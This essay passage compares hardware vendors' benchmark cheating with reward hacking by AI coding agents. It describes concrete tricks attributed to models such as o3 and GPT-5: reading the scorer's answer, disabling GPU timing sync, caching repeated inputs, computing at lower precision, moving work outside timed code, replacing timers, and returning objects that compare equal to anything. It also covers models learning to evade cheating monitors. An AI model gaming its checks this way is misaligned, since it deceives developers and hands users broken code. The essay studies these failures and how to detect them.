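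The table leaves out every case that nobody caught, so it probably makes the renaming test look more effective than it is. Renaming exposes cheating that depends on a name, but not a compiler that reacts to a pattern of code, since the pattern is still there. AnandTech's survey of October 2013 caught eight of 13 devices, which gives some idea of how much a systematic search can turn up. Before that summer, hardly anyone outside the industry seems to have known that phones cheated on benchmarks.

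### Base and peak

By the end of 1993, vendors were compiling each of the 20 programs in SPEC's 1992 suites with its own list of settings. One vendor set 18 parameters for a single program. Some of these settings were unsafe because they let the compiler make assumptions that might be false, such as that two pointers never refer to the same place in memory. A false assumption can make the program crash or give wrong answers.

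SPEC responded with baseline rules, which it called an attempt to keep vendors from applying "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology" to a general benchmark. Tech Monitor reported that SPEC had taken parts of a proposal from Hewlett-Packard, and that vendors who published a peak score would soon have to publish a base score beside it. SPEC then backed down and decided that vendors only had to make base results available. At the end of that year the newsletter Benchpress, as quoted by Tech Monitor, said it had come across no vendor that had put base results in its press releases and product materials since July.

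Voluntary disclosure failed completely there, in about as clean a trial as the industry has run. SPEC made base results mandatory with its next suite, SPEC95. According to SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks*, base results could use at most four compiler options, plus any that a program needed to compile. SPEC admitted that four was an arbitrary number. Testers now had to use SPEC's tools to build the programs, run them, pick the median time and write the report, so they could no longer build a program by hand or report only their fastest run.

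In *Truth in SPEC Benchmarks*, Mirghafori, Jacoby and Patterson (1995) studied how much tuning added to scores on the 1992 suites. Across six vendors, published peak scores were 11% higher on average than base scores, from changes in compiler settings alone. When they tried to reproduce published scores, they found tuning that they considered unrealistic, some of it not obvious from the reports. They proposed an alternative, "SPECsimple", which allows only the compiler's plain optimisation switch, shared libraries and a standard system configuration. Their SPECsimple scores were 65% to 86% of the advertised peak.

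The advertised scores were 16% to 54% higher than those the three researchers got from a simple build (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16 and 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54). If peak scores were typically 11% above base, then base scores were roughly 5% to 39% above a simple build. The estimate is rough because the 11% is an average over vendors and the other figures come from particular machines, but it suggests that base removed the smaller part of the gap. A vendor's engineers can spend months finding the four best options for a whole suite, which no ordinary customer will do.

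Requiring base results changed what vendors published. Digital, IBM and Sun at first reported no peak results for SPEC95, and a leading trade newsletter listed only base scores. SPEC still requires testers to disclose base results, and peak results have remained optional.

The cap of four options has gone. It was easy to get around, because a vendor could put ten optimisations behind a single switch. The 2026 rules instead ban particular kinds of tuning from base. One is the assertion flag, which the tester uses to promise the compiler something it couldn't work out from the source code. Another is feedback-directed optimisation, in which the tester compiles a program, runs it on sample data, and compiles it again using what the first run revealed. Testers may use feedback-directed optimisation for peak, but only with the training data that SPEC supplies, because training on the data used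 for the timed run would let the compiler tune the program to that data.

Base limits the settings a tester can choose, but not what the compiler does once an ordinary setting is switched on. A vendor can therefore build special treatment for one program into the compiler and raise the base score too. SPEC needed its separate ban on benchmark specials to address this.

### Futuremark's rules and UL's delistings

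In June 2003 Futuremark had withdrawn the word "cheat" and described Nvidia's driver as an application-specific optimisation. By 23 September it had decided that such optimisations were unacceptable too, at least for its own benchmark. The four rules in Futuremark's press release of that day were short:

- A driver must not change the rendering quality that 3DMark asks for.
- It must not detect 3DMark, directly or indirectly, unless Futuremark approves this to work around a specific hardware error.
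- It must not use data gathered from running 3DMark.
- General optimisations are fine if the picture stays mathematically consistent with Microsoft's reference rasterizer.

Futuremark accepted that drivers might replace a game's instructions to make it run faster, but argued that doing the same in 3DMark benefits no one because nobody plays it. Tero Sarkkinen, who ran its sales and marketing, said the rules came out of several months of talks with all the main hardware makers. The exception for hardware errors addressed Carmack's point that driver writers sometimes have to recognise a program to work around its bugs. Futuremark decided when the exception applied, so a vendor could no longer detect the benchmark first and explain it as a bug fix later.

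Futuremark later began approving individual drivers too, and its results pages show a warning when a score comes from an unapproved driver. Approval can screen out drivers known to cheat, but not those whose cheating the tests miss.

Banning benchmark detection didn't stop it. Intel's driver recognised 3DMark Vantage by file name in 2009, Huawei's phones recognised the mobile version in 2018, and the REDMAGIC phones did so this year. The rule did settle the argument that had lasted weeks in 2003. Once the ban was in writing, UL only had to show that two identical tests with different names got different scores, and no longer had to prove that a vendor meant to deceive anyone or that the picture got worse.

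Since the Galaxy S4, phone makers have defended their benchmark results by saying that they simply show what the hardware can do. Nubia, which makes the REDMAGIC phones, made a similar argument to Android Authority: "We believe the user should decide how to balance power and heat." UL's current rules partly accept this argument by allowing fast modes that users can turn on, provided they are off by default and the phone treats the benchmark like any other app. But on the REDMAGIC 11 Pro, something resembling the phone's "Diablo" mode came on when 3DMark started, without the user choosing it, and UL found no way to turn it off. REDMAGIC had itself advised against using Diablo mode for long periods because of the heat. UL measured more than 50°C on parts of the phone's surface and told owners not to run 3DMark's stress tests on it.

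Delisting is a fairly good penalty because it takes away the high ranking the vendor wanted. A delisted phone appears at the bottom of UL's list of the best smartphones with no rank and no score. OnePlus lost nothing by promising to stop cheating in January 2017, and within five months it had a new phone that cheated again. Huawei lost four rankings in 2018 and said it would open its fast mode to users, which reviewers had wanted all along. Two companies are limited evidence, though, and a delisting affects only one chart. It also comes after the launch reviews and doesn't change scores the maker has already printed in its advertisements.

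### Replacing the suite

Rules and penalties don't help when the benchmark itself is too easy to exploit. In a newsgroup post, *gcc as benchmark*, John Mashey (1995), one of SPEC's founders, wrote that even a carefully built benchmark degrades over time, partly through compiler writers' "frenzied efforts to crack them" and partly because compilers naturally improve. He gave matrix300 as an example of natural improvement. In both cases the score no longer measures what it used to, and the remedy is to choose new programs.

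When SPEC replaced its 1992 suites with SPEC95, it tried to keep out kernels, which are benchmarks that spend a long time in one or a few small loops. *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* (1995) describes them as "under attack" from increasingly clever compilers. The old suite also has to be retired, since vendors would otherwise go on quoting whichever one suits them. Reilly (1996), in *Fading Into The Sunset*, announced that SPEC would stop selling the 1992 suites and stop publishing results for them that July, less than a year after SPEC95 came out.

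When SPEC95 appeared, SPEC's president, Kaivalya Dixit, said in a press release that new suites were needed "every two to three years to ensure a level playing field" (SPEC 1995). SPEC has not kept that pace since. Its suites date from 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026, with gaps of 3, 3, 5, 6, 11 and 9 years. A vendor with nine years to study a fixed set of programs can find many ways to optimise for them. Intel's xalancbmk optimisation appeared in compiler versions from 2022 on, five years after SPEC published the benchmark and four years before it published a new suite.

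The gaps between versions are probably long because each version takes so much work. For the 2026 version, released in May, the committee evaluated more than 70 candidate applications and kept 38, from which it made 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the previous version (SPEC, 2026). The new version has more than twice as many lines of source code, and its single-copy suites need 64 gigabytes of memory, up from 16.

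Larger programs are harder to special-case because their running time is usually spread over more code. Longer lists of benchmarks also reduce the effect of any one program. Each of the four suites has at most 14 benchmarks. In a suite of 14, doubling the speed of one raises the composite by 5.1%, compared with 7.2% in a suite of ten. Intel's gain on xalancbmk, if it really was a factor of 2.37, would have raised the composite by 6.4% instead of 9%. That is a modest improvement, and xalancbmk was already a program of realistic size.

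SPEC also changed its rules in a way that would have held down libquantum scores. Testers may no longer let the compiler spread a program over several cores in the suites that run many copies at once, but they still may in the suites that time a single copy. The single-copy suites now include programs written to use many cores, so readers should no longer mistake the integer score for the speed of one core.

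A new benchmark suite avoids the tricks developed for the old one but has weaknesses of its own. Sealcrypto's score jumped in the first months after release, even though nobody was gaming the benchmark.

Replacing a suite also creates problems for users. Scores from the 2017 and 2026 suites aren't comparable, so a buyer who wants to compare a new server with a five-year-old one needs someone to test the old model again. A licence costs $3,000, or $2,000 until early November for owners of the previous version, and is free for universities. According to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*, SPEC dropped the Blender rendering test and the x264 video encoder without replacing them, so people who used those two to estimate how their own work would run will need another source.

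### Peer review and audit

SPEC and the TPC both publish vendors' own measurements but check them in quite different ways. SPEC explicitly assumes that the tester "is honest". It says that SPEC CPU has no independent auditors and relies on reproducibility and peer review.

Reproducibility means that anyone should be able to buy the parts named in a result, run the suite, and get about the same score. This rules out a compiler known only by an internal code name and unavailable to customers. Peer review means that SPEC's committee examines a result before it goes on SPEC's website. The committee for SPEC CPU includes AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and Nvidia, so the reviewers are often the submitter's competitors and have a strong incentive to be thorough.

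Review is voluntary. A company can advertise a score without sending it to SPEC first, as long as it follows the rules. But if anyone with a SPEC licence publishes a result without marking it as an estimate, any member may demand the raw file, including the full description of the machine. The members must receive the file within ten working days, and it then becomes public. In SPEC's example, Company A advertises a score of 1,000, and the raw file shows that it used 50 chips in single-user mode. Company B may then publicize this and add that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips in normal use.

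Reviewing result files before publication works well against anything visible in them, such as unusual hardware, odd settings or a missing patch. It works badly against a trick inside a compiler that everybody uses under its ordinary name, because a reviewer reading the list of compiler settings can't tell that one of them now does something special to one program. More than 2,600 results with Intel's xalancbmk optimisation ended up in SPEC's database, many of them from server makers who knew no more about it than the reviewers did. SPEC did catch it eventually, which suggests that members keep looking after publication.

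The TPC requires an independent, certified auditor to approve each result before publication. The auditor has no product to sell and examines the system itself. This closes the gap that SPEC leaves open for private claims. Auditing wouldn't have stopped Oracle's discrete transactions, though, because they complied with the rules of the time. Auditors enforce existing rules, so someone still has to write a rule that covers the trick, as the TPC did with Clause 0.2.

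Audits add to the cost of a test that is already expensive to run. Some years after the Oracle dispute, Tech Monitor reported critics' complaints that the cost of benchmarking had become a barrier to competition, particularly for smaller software vendors, and in some cases took money from core research. SPEC's lighter system is one reason a small server maker, or an enthusiast with a Raspberry Pi, can have a result in its database.

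Neither system is clearly better than the other, but I'd give both some credit for letting competitors check published results. *SPEC Retrospective* (Henning, 2022) describes a computer maker's 1985 performance guide with ten pages of detailed timings. The guide compared only the company's own machines, using an assembly-language benchmark that it kept private, so no competitor could have caught an error, whether accidental or deliberate.

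MLPerf, the main benchmark for AI hardware, draws on both approaches. An industry consortium called MLCommons runs it, and the rules forbid a system from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently because of it. Submitters review one another's results, and the consortium audits some submissions. The inference benchmark, which times trained models as they answer requests, has also included compliance tests that submitters run on their own systems. One test sends the same input repeatedly and compares the speed with that for varied inputs. A system that secretly stored its earlier answers would be much faster on the repeated input.

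That is a perturbation test that every submitter must undergo before publication, whereas phone makers faced one only if a reviewer got suspicious. Its weakness is that submitters know in advance what it will change. UL's renamed copy of 3DMark is harder to cheat on because manufacturers have never seen it, but outsiders have to trust UL's result.

### What enforcement costs honest testers

The harshest measures have penalized people who did nothing wrong. For example, Primate Labs issued a blanket warning about Intel's BOT, but owners have to enable the tool themselves, so many of the flagged Geekbench results, perhaps most, were run without it.

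SPEC attached its notes on xalancbmk to the results of server makers like xFusion, which had used a compiler that anyone could buy and probably didn't know that it treated one program specially. Readers also learn nothing from the notes about the other nine programs in the suite, whose times SPEC didn't question. SPEC could have published a composite score without xalancbmk beside the marked one. The rules allow it to republish old results under an adapted metric, so it seems to have decided against this more because of the effort than on principle.

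Testers can just as easily miss cheating, because every benchmark varies a little from run to run. In 2003, ATI's total score in 3DMark03 would have cleared the company, because the drop was within the margin of error, but the fourth game test revealed the cheating. Checking each workload separately makes a test more sensitive, but with dozens of workloads a few will move by chance, and a careless tester may mistake that for cheating. Repeating the runs and taking the median, as SPEC does with ten runs when checking for benchmark-specific optimizations, prevents most of these errors but takes more machine time.

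## How closely does this match what AI systems do when rewarded for speed?

AI agents now do some of the work of making code faster. An agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and reads the results in a loop. Developers can train agents with a reward for speed, or keep whichever version of the code ran fastest. Either way, a fake speedup scores as well as a real one unless somebody checks.

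METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains some of the clearest early examples. METR, a research group that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics card (GPU). The scoring program calculated the correct answer for comparison. The code o3 wrote searched the running scoring program for that answer and returned it, and ran a real kernel only if the search failed. It also disabled the step that makes the clock wait until the GPU has finished, so the kernel seemed to take almost no time.

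Nvidia's driver of 2003 treated 3DMark03 in much the same way.

### The five forms, with agents in place of vendors

Code written by AI agents can detect benchmarks in almost the same way as a phone that looks for Geekbench's package name. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes how SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up real software projects, guards against programs that look up which function called them. Such a program can tell a timing loop from a correctness test and behave differently in each.

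Agents also do less work than the test asks for. The most common trick that *PerfAgent* reports is caching, in which a program saves its first answer and returns it whenever the timer repeats the question. Suppose a timer calls a function 50 times with the same input, and each honest call takes 100 milliseconds. With caching, the first call takes 100 milliseconds and the other 49 take almost nothing, so the average drops to 2 milliseconds. The function looks 50 times as fast, but a user with new data each time gains nothing. (Caching is good engineering when users really do repeat their requests, as with Oracle's materialized views.)

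*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that optimise scientific code, gives a real example. Its developers deliberately relaxed their protections and timed every run on the same input. In that test, an answer from the model Qwen3.8-27B was measured at 5,309 times the speed of the original code. On new inputs it was 20 times as fast, which is still a large, real improvement. Caching accounted for the remaining factor of 265.

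In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia had agents optimise 235 GPU kernels taken from 124 AI models. Some agents calculated with 16-bit numbers where the problem specified 32-bit ones, then converted the result back to 32 bits. Nvidia's drivers probably did something similar when running Futuremark's shaders in 2003. Lin and colleagues allow the lower precision if the result stays within tight error limits, which is close to the standard that Futuremark applied to pictures. Other kernels did the calculation properly when the evaluator checked the answer but skipped it when the evaluator measured speed.

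An agent can also move work outside the timed part of a test. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model did this when its task was to speed up the training of a language model. It found a function that ran outside the timed part and moved all the relevant computation there, so only a quick lookup was timed. Intel's BOT also did some of its work before Geekbench started timing, but that work was preparation, and the benchmark's own calculations were still timed.

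Agents also write special code for benchmarks. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 deliberately slow C programs to seven combinations of a language model and the agent software around it. One agent worked out the pattern in the validation program's tests and rewrote the code to fit. The rules that Cui and colleagues added afterwards suggest what some of these shortcuts looked like. One rule requires a dictionary to return values that the program has stored, instead of deriving them from the keys. If a test always stores "value 17" under "key 17", a program can give the right answers without storing anything.

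Deciding what counts as special code is as hard here as it was for SPEC. *GSO* (2025) is a benchmark in which agents try to match speedups that human experts achieved in real software. The GSO team's *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a case in which GPT-5 had to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a widely used Python library. GPT-5 built a table of the answers for all 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers and looked them up. The team called this reward hacking because it helped only the kind of input that some tests used, and because it replaced part of NumPy's public interface with a cruder function. But any program that takes exponentials of large sets of 16-bit numbers should run faster this way. SPEC's committee might well have accepted the table and objected only to the way GPT-5 installed it.

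Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a much worse case, similar to the faulty eqntott compilers. A data library can fetch rows very quickly if their numbers are consecutive. The human expert's code checked every number in the list, but the model's code checked only the first, middle and last. If asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it would treat them as consecutive and return rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. GSO's tests didn't include such a list.

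There seems to be no documented case of an agent raising a clock frequency to win a speed test. Most agents probably couldn't, since they work in restricted environments, and Lin and colleagues also fixed the GPU's clock at 1,500 megahertz. The closest case is in *HPCAgent-Bench*, where agents tried to use a GPU in tests meant for the processor. Intel's driver did the reverse in 2009 by giving the processor some of the graphics work in 3DMark Vantage.

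There also doesn't seem to be a documented case of an agent that timed its code many times and reported only the fastest run. Agents do often provide less evidence for their speedups than people do, but that is a different problem from reporting only a flattering measurement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a comparison in which 45.7% of 324 performance changes by agents included an explanation of how they had been checked, against 63.6% of 83 changes by people.

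| Form of gaming | Vendor example | Nearest example from AI agents | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the test | Phones with lists of benchmark apps | Code that checks whether a timing loop called it | Very close |
| Doing less work | Nvidia's clipping planes in 3DMark03 | Cached answers; 16-bit arithmetic in place of 32-bit | Very close |
| Substituting special code | Compilers built around eqntott | Code fitted to the validation program | Close |
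| Hardware in a state users don't get | Samsung's graphics clock | GPU use in processor tests; no known clock boosting | Loose |
| Selective reporting | Vendors quoting only peak scores | None known | None |

Agents also tamper with the clock or the answer checker, which none of the vendors in the earlier cases did. Lin and colleagues found agents that replaced the functions that measure time. In a second example from METR, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything the scorer compared it with, so it never had to calculate an answer. Vendors rarely had the chance to do this because reviewers and benchmark makers controlled the test program, but an agent often works in the same environment as the program that scores it.

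### How often agents fake speedups

The published rates range from under 1% to over 70%. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

In its 2025 tests, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30%. METR suggested that the rate might be higher because o3 could read the whole scoring function on the research tasks, but noted that those tasks were also harder and used different agent software. On one of the research tasks, o3 cheated in every run. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, an independent tester ran o3 ten times on the task of speeding up a script that trains a language model, and a second AI system judged all ten runs to be reward hacking.

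The GSO team also used GPT-5 as a judge. When a change passed the tests, GPT-5 compared it with the expert's solution several times, and the majority verdict counted. The team adjusted the judge after checking hundreds of its verdicts by hand. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that 30% of attempts were hacks, but the post doesn't make clear whether this is an average or the maximum for any model. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts. GSO counts a task as solved only if the agent reaches 95% of the expert's speedup, and only 1% to 5% of all attempts were hacks that met this threshold. Even so, o3 fell from second to sixth place when the team removed them.

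In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on four kinds of office and programming work that offered tempting shortcuts, and used fixed rules to find cheating in the logs. Cheating was most common overall on the performance tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, GPT-4o cheated 1.0% of the time, o3 14.5% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 15.8%. One model's reasoning was that changing the number of iterations would improve its reported speedup and was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

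The highest figures come from an earlier study included as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Three models optimised 43 GPU kernels and ten algorithms while seeing only a public score. In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs, the public score improved but a private one did not.

Calling all of these reward hacking seems too strong. A kernel's private score was how fast a complete AI model trained with it. If a kernel takes up 1% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves 0.5%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. Such a kernel would count as a hack under this definition, though it is more like LLVM's speedup of sealcrypto than Nvidia's clipping planes. When Zhao and colleagues later examined agents that built whole programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures were programs whose parts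 didn't work together.

| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Hacks by o3 | 0.7% on software tasks, about 30% on research tasks |
| *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* | Hacks according to an AI judge | 30% of attempts; 1% to 5% at the strict bar |
| Lin and colleagues | Kernels flagged as hacks | 14.5% of submissions |
| Thaman | Rule-breaking on performance tasks | 0% to 15.8%, depending on the model |
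| Cui and colleagues | Shortcuts that an expert confirmed | 7 of 84 combinations of agent and task |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gains on the public score only | 73.8% for kernels, 46.8% for algorithms |
| *HPCAgent-Bench* | Submissions sent for manual inspection | 54 of 10,633, or 0.5% |

The last two rows are the extremes. *HPCAgent-Bench* changes its inputs between runs and flags suspicious code automatically, so its agents had fewer chances to cheat successfully. Its flags identify only suspected cheating. Cui and colleagues had one expert review only the suspicious results, so their seven cases are probably an undercount. The table suggests that models from 2025 and early 2026 often tried to fake speedups on loosely protected tests, at rates that varied widely between models.

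Some agents cheated even though they could have done the work. On one of the PERFOPT-Bench tasks, a solver for large systems of equations, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 used the same shortcut. After Cui and colleagues banned such shortcuts and ran the task again, GPT-5.5 made the program 13.1 times as fast by legitimate means, while Kimi K2.6 achieved no speedup. Each result comes from a single run, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that you can't infer from a fake speedup whether the agent was capable of a real one.

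### What a vendor has that a model lacks

A vendor that cheats needs engineers to write the code and keep quiet about it. It also risks angry customers, bad reviews and lawsuits like the one over the Galaxy S4. None of this restrains a model in training. If a fake speedup earns a high reward, training makes the behaviour more likely, and any embarrassment falls on the developer.

Attempts are also far cheaper than weeks of engineers' time. Zhao and colleagues paid about $39,000 for some 2,000 agent runs, or roughly $19 each. With that many attempts, agents will eventually find a mistake in the scoring program. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a group of cooperating agents, counts 305 fixes that the developers made to 114 sets of training tasks during training, even though they had audited the tasks beforehand. Some of the tasks were simply broken, but others leaked their hidden tests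 or solutions. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers let an agent search their training tasks for exploits, and it found many that they hadn't seen during training and that their existing clean-up procedures had missed.

Selecting by score can even preserve cheating that the agent might otherwise have abandoned. In one SpecBench run, an agent had to write a C compiler. An early version was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version only stored the right outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the hidden tests, and the search software kept it because it had the higher visible score. That choice involved no intent to deceive, and it was a little like compiler developers keeping every change that speeds up their test programs.

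Samsung dropped its list of benchmark apps after the bad press, at least for a time. But a model starts each task without any record of earlier ones, so a scandal changes its behaviour only if the developer retrains it. o3 could tell that its cheating went against the user's wishes. When METR asked whether the plan for its fake kernel matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat had almost no effect in the script-optimisation task, where o3 still planned to cheat in most runs.

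Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own progress for signs of reward hacking. The best version of this cut the rate on GPU kernels from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on algorithms from 44.1% to 64.8%.

In one respect models are easier to deal with than vendors, because they often write down what they are doing. o3 described the returned answer as a shortcut in a comment in its kernel, and no vendor's driver came with a comment like that. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the cheating episodes by models whose reasoning was visible. Models may stop being so open if developers punish them for it. METR warned that training a model against a monitor that looks for cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and pointed to some early evidence that this happens. Vendors also often switched to other tricks after they were exposed.

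The harm also falls on different people. Someone who bought a phone with boosted benchmarks still had a working phone, but code that an agent has rigged for a timer may be useless or wrong in practice. In another GSO case, a Gemini model sped up a Python library by deleting a step that let users save certain objects to a file, and the tests didn't check for this.

### Does the habit spread?

A company that cheats on a graphics benchmark doesn't necessarily falsify its accounts, since different people handle those. But one trained model may optimise code, review other people's code, run experiments and answer questions, so a habit it learns in one job could show up in the others.

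The tests above already show cheating spreading to some tasks where it isn't rewarded. METR pointed out that o3 received no reward for high scores in METR's evaluations, so the model presumably learned to cheat during training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same basic design and early training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, cheated in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), cheated in 13.9%. Its rate was high on all four kinds of task, from 12.1% on data processing to 15.8% on performance work. The two models differ in more than the use of rewards, so this is strong evidence of a link but doesn't prove that the rewards caused the cheating.

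There is also evidence that learning to cheat can affect behaviour that has little to do with scores. Thaman summarises an experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which a model learned to exploit coding tasks like those Anthropic uses in real training. In some tests, the model then sabotaged work or pretended to share its developers' goals. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. Thaman also describes an experiment in which models trained on many harmless examples of cheating went on to cheat in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones.

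*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the hope that a model would not go on to wider misbehaviour if it believed that exploiting a test was acceptable. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that portrayed reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then rewarded it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by storing the expected answers. The documents did not prevent wider misbehaviour.

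Cheating can also pass from one model to another, because developers often train a model on examples that another model wrote, and some of those examples may contain cheating. Zhao and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* (2026) as showing that cheating in 1% of the examples was enough to cause severe reward hacking in later training. Phone makers that used MediaTek's software similarly inherited benchmark boosting.

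These experiments don't show how much dishonesty would spread from a speed reward in particular. They used coding tasks with exploitable tests, some built specifically to produce cheating. There seems to be no published experiment that trains a model only to make code faster, lets it cheat, and then looks for dishonesty elsewhere. I expect some spread because the tricks overlap so much, but nobody knows how much.

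### Benchmark detection and models that notice a test

Researchers worry that a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently as a result. This resembles benchmark detection, and in both cases the basic danger is that the measured behaviour no longer predicts behaviour in use.

But a phone that cheats recognises benchmarks from a list of app names, which an investigator can find or get round by renaming the app. A model that infers that a task is probably a test has no such list. Renaming a file would not prevent the inference, which could rest on anything from an artificial-sounding request to a suspiciously tidy set of files. The tester would have to make the whole task indistinguishable from real work.

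Recognising a test may also move the score in different directions for phones and AI models. A phone scores higher when it recognises a benchmark, but a model that recognises a safety test might cheat less than it normally would, and so look more honest than it is.

Most of the faked speedups described here don't need this kind of awareness. Thaman distinguishes such awareness from exploiting the mechanics of a test, such as a script that checks only whether a file exists. The instructions in that study didn't mention evaluation or monitoring, and models found the loopholes by looking around while they worked. METR told o3 that its work would help scientists and had real consequences, but the model still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR thought o3 could probably tell the scenario was artificial, so the result doesn't show what the model would do in a real laboratory.

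Code that looks for a timing loop is directly equivalent to a phone's list of benchmark apps. A tester can expose it with the methods that worked on drivers and phones, because the check is in the code, where anyone can read or alter it.

### Are incentives the whole explanation?

A sceptic could say that the vendor record teaches AI developers only that people and machines both do whatever earns a reward, which was already obvious without thirty years of examples from compilers and phones.

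Part of this also holds for AI models. Thaman found that closing obvious loopholes cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while the models completed almost as many tasks as before. When honest work became harder but the shortcuts stayed the same, every model cheated more, and the two Claude models that had never cheated began to do so in 1% to 2% of cases. These results are roughly what a theory based on incentives would predict.

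The theory doesn't explain well who cheats. METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, yet it knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR did see that in rare cases. Thaman's 13 models faced the same tasks and instructions, but their cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Phone makers differed too. AnandTech's survey found no boosting by Motorola or Google, although they presumably wanted good reviews as much as Samsung did.

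I think a sceptic would be right to answer that past rewards shaped these habits in the first place. R1-Zero's training points that way, and a company's culture may depend on what its managers have rewarded. But this makes the theory too broad to help us decide what to look for. The vendor record is more specific. Anyone who knew how Nvidia's driver treated 3DMark03 would have had good reason to look for skipped work, reduced precision and code that behaves differently during a test, and agents have since produced all three. But that person might not have thought to check whether the timer still worked.

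## Which industry rules could be carried over to a speed reward?

The industry wrote its rules for human testers, whom competitors can question later. A training run may assign thousands of speed rewards a day, so the scoring program has to make every check itself before assigning the reward. Six of the rules still carry over fairly directly.

### Change the name, the inputs and the form

The renaming test that exposed many phones is easy to automate. The scoring program can time each submission under a random file name, on fresh inputs, and with harmless edits to the test code, such as the register swaps Futuremark used. This catches code that looks for a known file or returns stored answers.

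*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, generates its speed-test inputs at grading time. It also checks correctness and speed on different inputs, so a function can't save its answers during one check and return them during the other. Lin and colleagues found GPU programs that recognised a repeated input by its memory address, so their test harness now moves the data by 256 bytes before every timed run.

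The best evidence that such a check works during training comes from logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find rules such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A model could cheat by listing the answers ("train0 goes east, train1 goes west"). A checker that looks only at those trains accepts the list, but if it first renames train0 to t1, the list fails and a real rule still works. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the checker. With the plain checker, the gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles opened partway through training and kept growing, while with the renaming checker it stayed near zero throughout.

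Changing names and inputs doesn't stop a program that cuts precision on every input or tampers with the clock. It also takes some design work, because somebody has to write a generator whose variants are all about equally hard. Otherwise the reward depends partly on which variant an agent gets.

### Require the gain on held-out workloads

SPEC can clear a suspected benchmark special if the optimization speeds up an independent program. A speed reward can apply the same test by counting only gains that also appear on workloads the agent hasn't seen. Zhao and colleagues defined a hack as a gain that fails this test, and they compared the sizes of the gains on visible and held-out workloads. A developer could reward only the smaller of the two gains. An agent that made the visible workload 60% faster and the held-out one 10% faster would then get credit for 10%.

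Testing on a hidden workload catches code fitted to one test, even if the code does nothing dishonest. It misses tricks that work equally well on the hidden workload, which may resemble the visible one too closely. Cui and colleagues concluded that passing hidden tests wasn't enough, since a program can give the right outputs and still exploit some quirk of the measurement.

The rule can also be unfair. An engineer who tunes a program for the one workload a company runs every night is doing good work, but a held-out test would give no credit for it. Cui and colleagues argue that a benchmark's designers must decide whether they want speed on one concrete workload or general skill at optimisation.

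Held-out workloads also become less useful once they contribute to the reward, because training can adapt to them even if no agent ever reads their code. SPEC replaces its suites after several years, but a developer running thousands of attempts a day may need new workloads much sooner.

### Check the answers as well as the time

SPEC checks the output of every run against the expected results, usually within a tolerance. A speed reward could likewise give nothing for a wrong answer, but an agent can exploit any gap between when the code is timed and when its output is checked.

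*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that its developers trained with a speed reward to write faster GPU code. The model learned to return an object that delayed the calculation until the checker compared it with the correct answer, after timing had ended. The developers responded by accepting only ordinary arrays of numbers. Some programs also passed the error check without doing the work properly. For example, if every correct answer is about 0.00001 and the checker allows an error of 0.0001, a program that returns only zeros would pass.

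Lin and colleagues reject all-zero answers unless the correct answer is zero, and repeat the check on several random inputs. They set most tolerances by running the reference program many times and allowing 1.25 times the absolute error needed to cover the variation in its results. The agents' most common trick was secretly calculating at lower precision, which accounted for 259 of the 589 rejected submissions.

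Checking the answers can't catch changes to behaviour that no test covers, as when a Gemini model deleted a file-saving feature in one of the GSO cases. The tolerance is always a compromise between allowing sensible approximations and rejecting sloppy work.

### Take the slower of two runs or the median of three

Running times vary by chance. Suppose one run in ten comes out 5% too fast. A scorer that times each program once gives undeserved credit 10% of the time. SPEC's methods lower that rate to 1% if the scorer takes the slower of two runs, because both would have to be too fast, and to 2.8% if it takes the median of three, because at least two would have to be.

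But an AI agent can submit far more often than a vendor. After 100 submissions with no real improvement, the chance that at least one gets undeserved credit is 63% if the score is the slower of two runs and 94% if it is the median of three. The fix is to time the winning program again and score it only on the new runs.

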